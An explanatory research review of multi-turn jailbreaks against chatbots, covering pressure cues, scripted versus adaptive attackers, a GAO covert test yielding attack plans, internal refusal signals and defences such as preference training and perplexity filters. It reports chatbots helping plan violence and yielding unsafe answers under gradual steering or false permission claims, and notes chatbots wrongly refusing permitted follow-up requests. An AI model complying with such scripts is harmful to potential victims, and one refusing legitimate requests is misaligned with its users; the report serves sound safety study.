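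Their test of tone isolates pressure better. They kept the customer's goal and facts the same but replaced polite requests with commanding, urgent ones. The failure rate rose from 48.4% to 54.9% on Mistral Large 3 and fell from 36.0% to 34.6% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The 153 tasks are variations on only 17 scenarios, so neither change is clear evidence of an effect.

When the comparison was repeated on all six models in longer conversations, where the customer first completes a separate, legitimate task, the average failure rate was 56.3% with either tone. The effect differed by model, from a 9-point rise on Claude Opus 4.8 to a 12-point fall on DeepSeek V3.2. An impatient tone may therefore affect particular models, but someone writing a script for many chatbots couldn't predict whether it would raise or lower the failure rate.

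The legitimate task itself made a much bigger difference. With polite customers, adding it raised the average failure rate from 39.3% to 56.3%, and the rate rose on every model. The task was unrelated to the forbidden request and gave the customer no new permission, so the increase is an effect of conversation history. Extra length doesn't seem to explain it. On the two models where the researchers tested this, the failure rate was 57.2% with the earlier task and 39.9% in conversations of similar length without it.

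After giving up on the forbidden request, the customer usually asks for something the policy allows, and a chatbot that wrongly refuses this also fails. Some failures may therefore come from too much suspicion, so the failure rates don't show how often chatbots granted the forbidden request.

In one of the 17 scenarios, which closely resembles the kettle example, a customer tries to return something after the deadline. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash handled all nine versions correctly. The three open models failed at least eight of the nine. The result for this customer would depend much more on which model the shop used than on which appeal the customer made.

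### How much of a script's success is due to pressure?

Urgency, authority and emotion probably account for at most a fifth of a multi-turn script's effect, and possibly none of it. The upper figure comes from the authority messages in DuET-PD and is a high estimate because those messages also contained arguments. The range is only a rough guide for harmful requests, since the clearest comparisons involve wrong answers. It also excludes the effect of the pretext, which can be large.

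The estimate is compatible with the larger effect of cues in single messages, where Meincke and colleagues' results imply an average gain of about 12 points, from 33.7% to 46.0%. Repetition can reduce the difference a cue makes. With five independent attempts at those rates, a user would succeed at least once 87% of the time without the cue and 95% with it, a gap of 8 points. Real attempts within one conversation aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a cue that helps with a single request may add little when the user keeps asking. Repetition can also increase the difference when a chatbot almost always refuses a request, because five attempts without the cue would still usually fail.

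A direct test would use one script with three cues that the tester could include or leave out, such as the rent (urgency), the manager (authority) and the tears (emotional pressure). Neutral text of the same length would replace any missing cue, giving eight versions with the same number of requests. Each cue would appear in half of the conversations, so every conversation would provide evidence about all three. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20% to 25% would require about 2,200 conversations, fewer than a tenth as many as Meincke and colleagues ran in their first experiment.

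## Does an attacker who adapts do better than a fixed script?

An attacker who adapts probably does better than a fixed script, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the adaptive attacker also had more attempts, different requests or a different judge.

In principle, the best adaptive attack does at least as well as the best fixed script, because an adaptive attacker can always choose to send the script. But people and programs can adapt badly, for instance by arguing with a refusal when starting a new conversation would have worked better.

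An adaptive attacker can use information from the chatbot's replies that a scriptwriter didn't have. If the shop's chatbot tells the customer with the kettle that it can make late refunds only for faulty goods, a customer who is improvising now knows what to claim, while a scripted customer keeps talking about his rent. The improviser can also continue after the script's five messages run out, an advantage that has little to do with adapting.

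### Government investigators and four chatbots

The most prominent recent test with adaptive attackers is *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff covertly tried to get Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to help plan attacks. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot resisted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but each also produced, in under 12 hours, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

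*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full GAO report, says the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. By its account, they first tried prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, and the follow-ups worked. GAO's own summary confirms that the safeguards reacted and that "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" got round them, but it doesn't mention the prewritten prompts.

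Adaptation may not fully explain GAO's result. The prewritten prompts came from published sources, so the developers may have known them and trained their models to refuse them. A newly written script might have succeeded where the published prompts failed.

The investigators were also persistent. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses for its reply to GAO, as many as a five-message script would produce in 65 runs. On three of the other services, the investigators switched from free to paid accounts to get higher usage limits. GAO did not run a control in which someone sent prewritten messages for equally long, so the results can't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of asking hundreds of times.

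OpenAI counted three of the 325 responses as falling short of its current policy, a rate of 0.9% per reply. If every reply independently had that chance of being substandard, a five-message script would get at least one substandard reply 4.5% of the time, and a user who sent 325 messages would get one 95% of the time. Real replies aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it, but the calculation still shows that OpenAI's figure and GAO's finding can both be correct.

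OpenAI counted individual responses that broke its policy, whereas GAO assessed whether the information as a whole would let someone carry out a plan. An attacker can assemble a plan from responses that are mostly acceptable on their own, so the other 322 responses may also have contributed to one. Grading each response separately would miss this.

Pretexts may also explain some of the investigators' success. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. A fixed script can include a pretext as easily as an improvised conversation can, although an improviser can change it if the chatbot starts to refuse. GAO withheld its investigators' techniques, so outsiders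 can't tell how much of the success came from pretexts.

### What four successes can establish

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out that GAO ran the experiment only once on each chatbot. One success shows that a chatbot can fail in this way, but it is little evidence of how often. Even if we treat the four tests as repetitions of one experiment, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%.

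Readers can't rank the companies from these results either, because GAO didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan, and no chatbot faced both scenarios. GAO acknowledges that investigators with more or less experience might have needed a very different amount of time.

The investigators checked the output more thoroughly than most jailbreak research does. They consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist, visited suggested locations, and looked into whether they could obtain suggested materials. They did not build anything, and they left some steps unverified because of safety and time constraints. Mascaro notes that the plans contained errors, including misplaced roads. GAO's standard was that a person could probably carry out the plan, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed.

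GAO says the chatbots contributed by assembling existing information within hours instead of weeks or months. That would be a serious benefit to an attacker, but the time saved is an estimate because GAO did not have a second group make plans using only the web.

Account-level safeguards were too slow to affect the tests. One company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or a fault. A short script would give such measures even less time to work.

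Google responded that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. They may well have done so, but Brinsa objects that the companies' promises can't replace running the tests again.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.1% and 100%

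Published results for a single model can differ even more. Kumarappan and Mujoo's fixed scripts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.1% of the time, based on the average of its rates for illegal activities and offensive content. In a separate experiment, an automated search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded 100% of the time. Adaptation alone almost certainly doesn't account for the full difference of 99.9 percentage points.

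The two experiments used different requests, and Gemini may refuse some requests more firmly than others. A Google filter separate from the model also blocked some of the scripts. If the search reached Gemini without that filter, it had an easier target.

The experiments also used different judges. A judge's false alarms inflate the success rate of a search much more than that of a script, because a search can stop at the first flagged reply. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a search through 50 replies per request would record a success on 92% of requests even against a chatbot that always refuses.

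A search makes many attempts by design, while each script had one, but the extra attempts probably don't explain the whole gap. On illegal activities, where Gemini did worst, the scripts succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, a hundred independent tries would have an 18% chance of at least one success, and reaching 95% would take about 1,500 tries. Adaptation could explain some of the remaining gap, as could differences in the requests, the judge and the filter.

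### Comparisons within one study

Comparisons are more trustworthy when the same researchers run both kinds of attack on the same requests. The closest example is Weng and colleagues' attack, which succeeded 11 to 30 percentage points more often when it ran afresh than when they copied over a finished conversation. The fresh attack had extra attempts, which exaggerates the benefit of adapting. But the copied conversation included compliant replies that a real script would lack, which may hide some of the benefit, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

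*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is more relevant to leading chatbots. It found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes against Anthropic's models. But an adaptive method such as TAP also sends more messages, so here too part of its advantage may be persistence.

A yoked control, a design used in psychology, would separate the effect of adapting from the effect of the messages themselves. The tester would record every message an adaptive attacker sends to a chatbot, whether or not the attack succeeds. The tester would then send the same messages in the same order to the same chatbot in a new conversation, ignoring its replies. Because both conversations would contain the same requests, pressure and number of turns, any difference in success would come from how well the messages fitted the replies.

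In the kettle example, this would mean replaying a successful customer's messages to a fresh copy of the shop's chatbot. If the first chatbot had asked for the manager's name and the second asked for a receipt, the next replayed message would still answer the question about the manager. If the replay got the refund anyway, responding to what the chatbot said hadn't mattered much.

Feng and colleagues also replayed persuasive conversations, but only the successful ones, and on different models. Including the failures is important because some conversations succeed partly by chance, and these are less likely to succeed again even if adaptation has no effect.

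A yoked control replays messages that an attacker wrote in response to another copy of the same chatbot, so the script still has some of the benefits of adaptation. A third group of conversations could use a script written without any access to the chatbot. The gap between the two scripts would show how much it helps to know the target in advance, and the gap between the replayed script and the live attacker would show how much it helps to respond in the moment.

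### Human testers in 2024

People often cite an older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024), in favour of adaptive attackers. Human testers spent several turns trying to jailbreak models with added defences. Their success rates were 19 to 65 percentage points higher than those of automated attacks, and exceeded 70% on harmful requests from HarmBench. Single-digit success rates had been reported for automated attacks against the same defences.

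Those automated attacks worked in a single turn, so the humans had the advantages of both a longer conversation and human judgement. The experiment also did not compare adaptive attacks with fixed ones, since automated single-turn attacks such as GCG can adapt too. It did show that a defence can look strong against the attacks its developers tested and still be weak against a person having a conversation.

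Automated attackers, including the five that Zhang and colleagues compared on GPT-5, can now hold conversations, so the 2024 gap between human and automated attackers is a poor guide to the gap today. Even a program that is less effective than a skilled person in each conversation can be more dangerous overall, because it can run thousands of conversations for little money.

### Chatbots that helped without being persuaded

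An attacker does not need to adapt if a fixed script already gets the chatbot to help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, which produced 720 replies. The conversations followed a preset escalation in which the user made his violent intentions obvious before asking for help.

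ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. Perplexity and Meta AI were the least safe, according to GMA Network.

This is almost the opposite of a persuasion script, which is meant to make a harmful request look acceptable. These users gave the chatbot every reason to refuse. Many of their questions were about possible locations and weapons, and a chatbot might answer some of those for anyone, but the earlier messages made them alarming. A chatbot that answered failed because it didn't take those messages into account, not because it gave in to pressure.

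To confirm this, the researchers would have needed to ask the same final questions without the earlier signs of violent intent. If a chatbot answered less often when those signs were present, the history affected its answers, but not enough; if it answered equally often, the history had no effect. The headline result also groups together chatbots that behaved very differently, because one that helped 51% of the time and one that helped every time both count among the eight.

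Claude did comparatively well against CCDH's preset conversations, but a few months later it gave GAO's investigators enough information for an attack plan. This is consistent with adaptive attackers being able to get past safeguards that stop fixed messages. However, GAO may have tested a different version of Claude, and its investigators could disguise their purpose. They also needed to succeed only once, whereas CCDH measured how often chatbots helped, and even the safest one it tested did not refuse every time.

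### Five turns of gradual steering

Researchers at the networking company Cisco showed in July 2026 that an attacker may need far fewer messages than GAO's investigators used. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and obtained information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation towards it. Success rates ranged from 8% to 88% depending on the model, The Next Web reports.

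It is unclear how far Cisco's researchers had scripted the five turns. An attacker can steer a conversation gradually by writing the steps in advance, as Kumarappan and Mujoo did, or by choosing each one after reading the last reply. Cisco's figures are evidence that a short conversation can be enough, but we can't tell whether they measure scripted or adaptive attacks.

Success depended heavily on the target, with odds about 84 times higher on the weakest model than on the strongest. The advantage from adapting in Weng and colleagues' experiment looks small by comparison, although their percentages come from different requests and models. An attacker who can choose the chatbot may gain more by switching to a weaker one than by improving the conversation.

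Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected against a sufficiently persistent user. If each five-turn conversation with the most resistant model independently had an 8% chance of success, a user who held 28 of them without adapting would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition would help less if the model's failures were concentrated in a few questions.

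### What real attackers type

Researchers' attacks may be more elaborate than those of people who actually misuse chatbots. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, analysed logs of real attackers' sessions with AI models and found that attackers often simply told the model they had permission to do what they were asking for help with.

A user can paste a pretext like this unchanged into any number of conversations. Its popularity suggests that some attackers don't think they need a series of carefully chosen appeals. It may also seem popular partly because careful attackers are probably underrepresented in the logs that analysts find.

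A common technique doesn't necessarily work. Chen and colleagues' BLUEPRINT attack succeeded about as often on GLM-4.7 after they removed its legitimacy cues. Attackers may claim permission because it changes the model's answer, or because it takes only one sentence and they have never tried leaving it out. Analysts could help settle this by using logs to compare how often a model refused similar requests with and without the claim, and to count the sessions in which the attacker gave up.

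## Why can earlier turns weaken a refusal?

Earlier turns probably weaken refusals for more than one reason. The explanation with the best experimental support is that a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so an early refusal makes later refusals more likely. Safety training that uses mostly single messages may also leave chatbots poorly prepared for longer conversations. Sometimes the earlier turns contain information about the user that makes a different answer appropriate. The explanation with the weakest support is that chatbots have picked up a human susceptibility to pressure.

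### Four explanations and what they predict

A language model predicts text, and in most text a speaker's next remark fits the previous ones. A chatbot that has answered four questions about burglary may answer a fifth because a refusal would not fit its earlier answers. If this explains the effect of earlier turns, the chatbot should be more likely to comply after giving helpful replies and less likely after refusing.

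Another possible cause is a gap in training. If developers train a chatbot to refuse mainly by using single harmful requests, it may refuse less reliably when such a request follows several other messages. Earlier turns on almost any topic could then weaken a refusal.

Chatbots also have to infer what users want from claims they can't check. A nurse who asks about overdoses after several questions about ward procedure probably has a good reason, and a fuller answer may help her patients. The same question after a message about despair calls for more caution. If inferred intent explains the effect, earlier turns should matter only when they give evidence of the user's purpose, and they should sometimes make the chatbot stricter.

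Finally, models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours. Meincke and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour without requiring human feelings. On this view, social pressure should weaken a refusal by itself.

| Explanation | Earlier turns should raise compliance if | They should not raise it if |
|---|---|---|
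| Consistency | They contain helpful replies | They contain refusals |
| Training gap | They differ from the training examples | Training covered similar conversations |
| Inferred intent | They make the purpose look legitimate | They are irrelevant or suspicious |
| Parahuman response | They apply pressure that works on people | They apply no pressure |

These predictions overlap. Consistency and the parahuman account both predict that foot-in-the-door will work, because wanting to be consistent is one of the human tendencies on Cialdini's list. A training gap and inferred intent both predict that a harmful request is more likely to succeed after several innocent-looking questions. A successful script rarely shows which explanation is right, so researchers have to change one part of the conversation at a time to tell them apart.

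### Carrying on as before

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, kept the last question of a multi-turn attack fixed and changed the history before it. Inserting a refusal lowered compliance wherever they put it, most strongly when it came late in the conversation or replaced the opening exchange. Because only the history changed, the refusal must have caused the drop. This fits well with the idea that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, although an earlier refusal could also be a sign that the user has harmful intent.

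Putting the same earlier exchanges in a different order also reduced compliance substantially. Inferred intent doesn't easily explain this, unless the reordered conversation made less sense. More history didn't always help the attacker, since keeping the last two exchanges worked less well than keeping only the last one.

Other experiments rule out the simplest version of the consistency explanation, in which a friendly history always helps the attacker. The earlier turns of Kumarappan and Mujoo's offensive-content scripts lowered the success rate on two OpenAI models, and a single harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models Jordan tested. A defender of the explanation could reasonably reply that answering a harmless question sets no precedent for answering a harmful one. The defender would then need to specify in advance how similar the earlier answers must be, because otherwise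 the explanation could fit any result.

It also seems to matter little whether the model wrote the earlier replies itself. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one. They trained a classifier to use a model's internal activity to classify the reply it was processing as harmful or harmless. They then gave two versions of Llama 3 8B the same harmful final reply, preceded by different amounts of the conversation that had produced it.

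With more earlier turns included, the classifier labelled less of the reply as harmful, and the first added turn usually made the biggest difference. Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave nearly identical results, even though the earlier replies no longer appeared as the model's own. People normally feel committed to statements they made themselves, so this result fits text prediction better than a human-like wish to keep one's word.

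When the researchers blocked the influence of the earlier replies, the final reply looked more harmful in some conversations and hardly changed in others. Where it hardly changed, the user's messages seem to have been the main influence. The team analysed only five conversations in depth, all successful attacks, so the results can't show how common either pattern is.

### Does safety training cover conversations?

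Salmani and Lewis (2026) report in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples of harmful requests. This claim is about published methods in general and may not apply to what the leading companies do now.

*TRACE* includes a proof that good results on such training examples do not guarantee safe replies in a conversation. Two models can do equally well on every training example, yet one may give no unsafe replies in a ten-turn conversation while the other gives ten. The proof does not show that real models differ in this way.

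Better evidence of a real gap comes from models that process both images and text. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that two small models with single-turn safety training scored about 73 for safety on single-turn tests, but only 27 and 24 on multi-turn tests. A model trained on multi-turn conversations did well on both. But the training methods differed in more than the number of turns, and the multi-turn tests may have been harder.

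Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar gap with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content. Circuit breakers had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but Crescendo still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the original model. Crescendo could take up to ten turns and could backtrack and retry up to ten times, so part of the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% may come from the extra attempts.

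Training on single exchanges can still help in conversations. TRACE used only such examples, yet it reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on five open models from 52.8% to 29.0%. The paper also derives a condition under which the benefit must carry over to conversations. Suppose training makes unsafe wording 100 times less likely after a single request, and moving that request into a conversation changes the probability by at most a factor of 5, both before and after training. Unsafe wording in the conversation then becomes at least four times less likely (100/5²). If the conversation can change the probability by a factor of 10, the guarantee disappears, because 100/10² is 1. The guarantee applies only to harmful aims that the training examples covered.

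Conversation length itself is probably not the main problem, because refusals weakened mostly within the first six replies when Salmani and Lewis tested three open models. Each model talked with a persistent user, played by a second copy of the same model, who made one of two harmful requests, about either medical advice or weapons. Averaged over the six combinations of model and request, 96% of first replies were safe, compared with 49% of sixth replies and 31% of fifty-first replies.

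A training gap could still explain this if the important difference is between one message and several. A tendency to stay consistent could also explain it, because an unsafe reply remains in the history and may encourage another. Increasingly blatant requests don't seem to be the cause, since the judge model generally rated the user's later messages as milder. But a user can pursue a harmful aim with a mild follow-up that refers to earlier turns. The experiment had no comparison conversations without a persistent user, and Salmani and Lewis say it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length.

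A single earlier exchange may do little to weaken a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless exchange on a related topic before each harmful request and measured an internal signal associated with refusal. The signal crossed its threshold for 93.0% of the requests when they came alone and for 89.5% when they followed the harmless exchange. This counts against the strongest version of the training gap, in which any history substantially weakens refusals, but it is weak evidence about the effect of five or fifty exchanges.

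### A warning signal over several turns

If safety signals depend on seeing a harmful request by itself, they should fade when the request is part of a conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* tested this on a signal that a detector called GradSafe reads from inside a model. The researchers extended GradSafe to conversations as follows:

1. The detector pairs the user's text with a short reply that agrees to help. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the probability of that reply.
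2. It compares this gradient with a reference direction, which the researchers obtained by averaging the gradients of known harmful requests. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. For a conversation, the detector ignores the chatbot's replies and scores the user's messages in overlapping groups of a fixed size.
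4. The highest score of any group becomes the score for the conversation.

The researchers applied this to 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by human testers and to 2,000 real conversations of similar length from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They also tested 149 automated Crescendo attacks that had succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen WildChat conversation, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

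| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, the signal from human attacks partly survived but weakened as the detector read more messages together. The researchers suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. The Qwen results don't fit this explanation, because the signal was weak throughout and reading all the messages together worked slightly better than reading them one at a time.

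On the Crescendo attacks, the detector did worse than guessing in every row but the first. When given three messages together, it scored a successful attack higher than an ordinary conversation only 31% of the time. The attackers' messages were polite and neutral, and the harmful material usually appeared in the chatbot's replies, which the detector did not receive.

The choice of harmless conversations also changed the results. With groups of three messages, the score for human attacks on Llama rose from 0.76 to 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 artificial ones about subjects such as cooking and travel. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones from WildChat. The researchers deliberately left some jailbreak attempts in the WildChat set, so some of those flags may have been correct.

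These findings are some evidence of a training gap, because a signal calibrated on single requests worked less well on conversations. But when the researchers built a new reference direction from multi-turn attacks, the score fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. That test used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to settle the question. The study also measured how well a detector works, not whether the model refused, and a chatbot might refuse a request that the detector misses or answer one that the detector flags.

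### Correlation and cause inside the model

Other researchers have tracked signals more closely connected with refusal. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. Subtracting the average list for requests it answers from the average list for requests it refuses gives a "refusal direction". The further the model's internal activity lies along this direction, the stronger the refusal signal.

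Li and colleagues measured this signal in Llama 3 8B during their own multi-turn attack. It was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 at the first turn of the attack, 0.08 at the second and −0.01 at the third. About 94% of the fall had happened by the first turn, when there was little or no history to continue, although they describe a steady movement away from refusal. The claimed role and softened wording in the opening message probably account for most of the fall. This fits inferred intent better than a gradual build-up, and it means that the conversation doesn't necessarily cause a fall in the signal that occurs during it.

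A model's refusal signal can be weak even when the model has detected the harm. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three small open models under three kinds of multi-turn attack. Over successive turns, the models' internal activity at the end of the user's message differed more and more between harmful and harmless conversations. But this difference was only weakly related to the difference between successful and failed attacks.

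This seems to contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found that harmful replies looked more harmless as the conversation went on, but the two teams measured different things. Husieva and Alvarez examined the user's messages and used multi-turn examples to find their strongest signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the chatbot's reply with a classifier trained on single exchanges. A model's activity could contain clear information about a harmful request without that information leading to a refusal.

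Husieva and Alvarez say that their results are correlational. This matters because a signal can predict a model's behaviour well without controlling it in a simple way, as *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) shows in tests of AI agents. A weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe actions in every model. When the researchers removed the signal, Command-R refused fewer harmful requests, as expected, but Qwen and Gemma refused more.

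Changing a model's internal activity and observing how its responses change provides stronger evidence. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) restored refusal in 12 of 13 cases this way, but tested single requests, not conversations. Li and colleagues changed the conversation history and measured compliance, which shows that history has a causal effect but not which internal process produces it.

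### Reading the user's purpose

Some changes in a chatbot's answers are desirable. In the garage example from DailySafe, the vehicle's height should affect the advice. A test of inferred intent therefore has to check both whether warning signs in the history make a chatbot stricter and whether reassuring signs make it more helpful.

In *TAF-MED* (2026), users said they intended to treat themselves, which should have made the chatbots cautious about medical guidance. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. In those 2,915 conversations, the second reply was unsafe 79.9% of the time after questions comparing the user with other people and 75.5% after educational questions, but only 21.5% after questions about obtaining medicine.

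The stated intention to self-treat never changed, so the chatbots seem to have given it less weight than how innocent the latest question looked. They may have been inferring intent badly. Educational questions worked almost as well as comparisons with other people, without any obvious social pressure, so the high rate for comparisons may not be due to social proof.

In the study, chatbots also sometimes gave a safe answer right after an unsafe one. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 (about 20%) had a safe third reply. The questions changed between turns, so this doesn't refute the consistency explanation, but any tendency to keep giving unsafe answers can't be very rigid.

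### How human is the response to pressure?

The word "parahuman" describes the single-message results fairly well. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that models "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience", yet the cues worked on most of the models tested. But calling a response human-like doesn't explain it, because the same cues may also change what a request appears to be for.

The evidence that pressure itself has an effect is weaker in longer conversations. Removing the pressure cues from BLUEPRINT made no clear difference, although that test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The parahuman account could also explain pressure failing to work, since human writing includes many people who ignore flattery or become suspicious when a stranger claims to be in a hurry. To be testable, the account has to predict which human response a model will imitate and when.

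Jordan's door-in-the-face results only partly fit the account. Retreating from a larger request seemed to help a little on every model, as it may with people. But the script as a whole backfired on some models, which a general human-like tendency doesn't explain.

Some evidence suggests that emotional conversations affect models internally. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how closely the internal activity of three open models matched their usual activity as a helpful assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to this state when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

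The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If this also holds for persuasion scripts, an emotional appeal in the second message may have little direct influence by the fifth. The result doesn't exclude an indirect effect, because the latest message in these simulations partly depended on what had come before.

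Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention that kept the internal activity of two of the models within its normal range. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that told the model to adopt a different persona. This is good evidence that drifting from the assistant role contributes to those jailbreaks, but the jailbreaks worked by assigning a role, not by pleading. The intervention also made replies less harmful in a simulated conversation with a user in distress, which is closer to emotional pressure but is only a single case.

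## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Training a model on persuasive conversations can make it much harder to talk out of a safe answer, at least in multiple-choice tests. Filters that look for unnatural text don't catch fluent persuasion, and a check that reads only the last message misses any request that depends on earlier ones. Guard models that read the whole conversation can catch more, but when abuse is rare, even an accurate one flags far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Much of the burden falls on legitimate users, especially people who work in biology and computer security.

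### Training a model to hold its ground

In the DuET-PD test, a user insists on one answer for three turns. Tan and colleagues used the same kind of conversation to train a defence for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had given way most often. They used direct preference optimisation, which gives a model pairs of replies to the same conversation and adjusts it so that the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

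The team built the pairs from the half of the questions it had set aside for training. Each time the user pushed a wrong answer, GPT-4o mini wrote a refutation, and one pair favoured this over Llama's original reply. A second pair favoured the correct option when the question was asked again. Each three-turn conversation therefore supplied six pairs.

Tan and colleagues trained two versions of Llama. "Resist" was trained to hold out against users who were wrong. "Holistic" was also trained to accept corrections, using pairs from conversations in which Llama had made a mistake and the user was right. The team also tried a much simpler defence without training, instructing the model to consider the evidence carefully, accept correct information and not be swayed by incorrect information.

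The table shows how often each version gave up a correct answer under misleading pressure, and how often it accepted a true correction.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Cautious instruction | 81.1% | 87.3% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
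| Resist training | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Holistic training | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

Resist training produced a model that almost never changed its position on safety, but it also accepted only about four of 329 true corrections. A shop's chatbot trained this way would resist the customer with the kettle, but if it misread a delivery date, it would keep giving the wrong date after the customer corrected it.

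Holistic training worked much better on safety questions. Accuracy after three misleading messages rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, and the model accepted true corrections about as often as before. Part of the gain came from higher accuracy before any persuasion, which rose from 72.0% to 89.0%. If that initial accuracy had stayed at 72.0% and only resistance to persuasion had improved, final accuracy would have been about 62%, so resistance accounts for most of the improvement.

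After the same training, the model abandoned nearly three-quarters of its correct answers to knowledge questions. This is probably because the right answer to a safety question is always the safe option, which a model can learn to recognise from its wording. A model that is unsure of the answer to a chemistry question cannot tell a false correction from a true one. Obviously harmful requests are more like the safety questions, but a pretext is more like the chemistry question because the chatbot cannot check a user's claim to be a criminologist.

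These results come from one small model choosing among printed options. The test questions were new to the model, but the kinds of appeal were the same as in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the resistance carries over to an unfamiliar tactic. TRACE, the defence that trained on single exchanges, provides better evidence about open-ended harmful requests. It cut the average success rate of multi-turn attacks seeking such content by a little under half.

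A model can also resist correction without any special training. Of the nine models, GPT-4o was the most resistant to misleading pressure on safety questions, but it also accepted the smallest share of true corrections, only 26.3%. It made few initial mistakes, and some of those may have been on questions with debatable official answers.

### Filters that fluent text passes

Chen and colleagues tested three common defences against BLUEPRINT, their automated four-turn attack, by placing each one between the attack's messages and GLM-4.7.

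| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Change in points | Messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.0% | | |
| Filter for unnatural text | Blocks messages that a language model finds very improbable | 70.5% | +0.5 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords each message before GLM-4.7 receives it | 76.8% | +6.8 | 0 |
| Guard model | Blocks messages that it classifies as harmful | 67.5% | −2.5 | 6 |

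The filter measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a message the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). For example, if every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Gibberish strings like those GCG finds score very high because almost every token in them is improbable. The filter blocked only messages that scored above 175, and BLUEPRINT's messages scored between 17 and 80.

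Because the filter blocked nothing, the half-point rise can only be random variation between runs. A stricter threshold probably wouldn't help. Language models tend to write more predictable text than people do, so the filter would block honest customers before it blocked an automated attacker.

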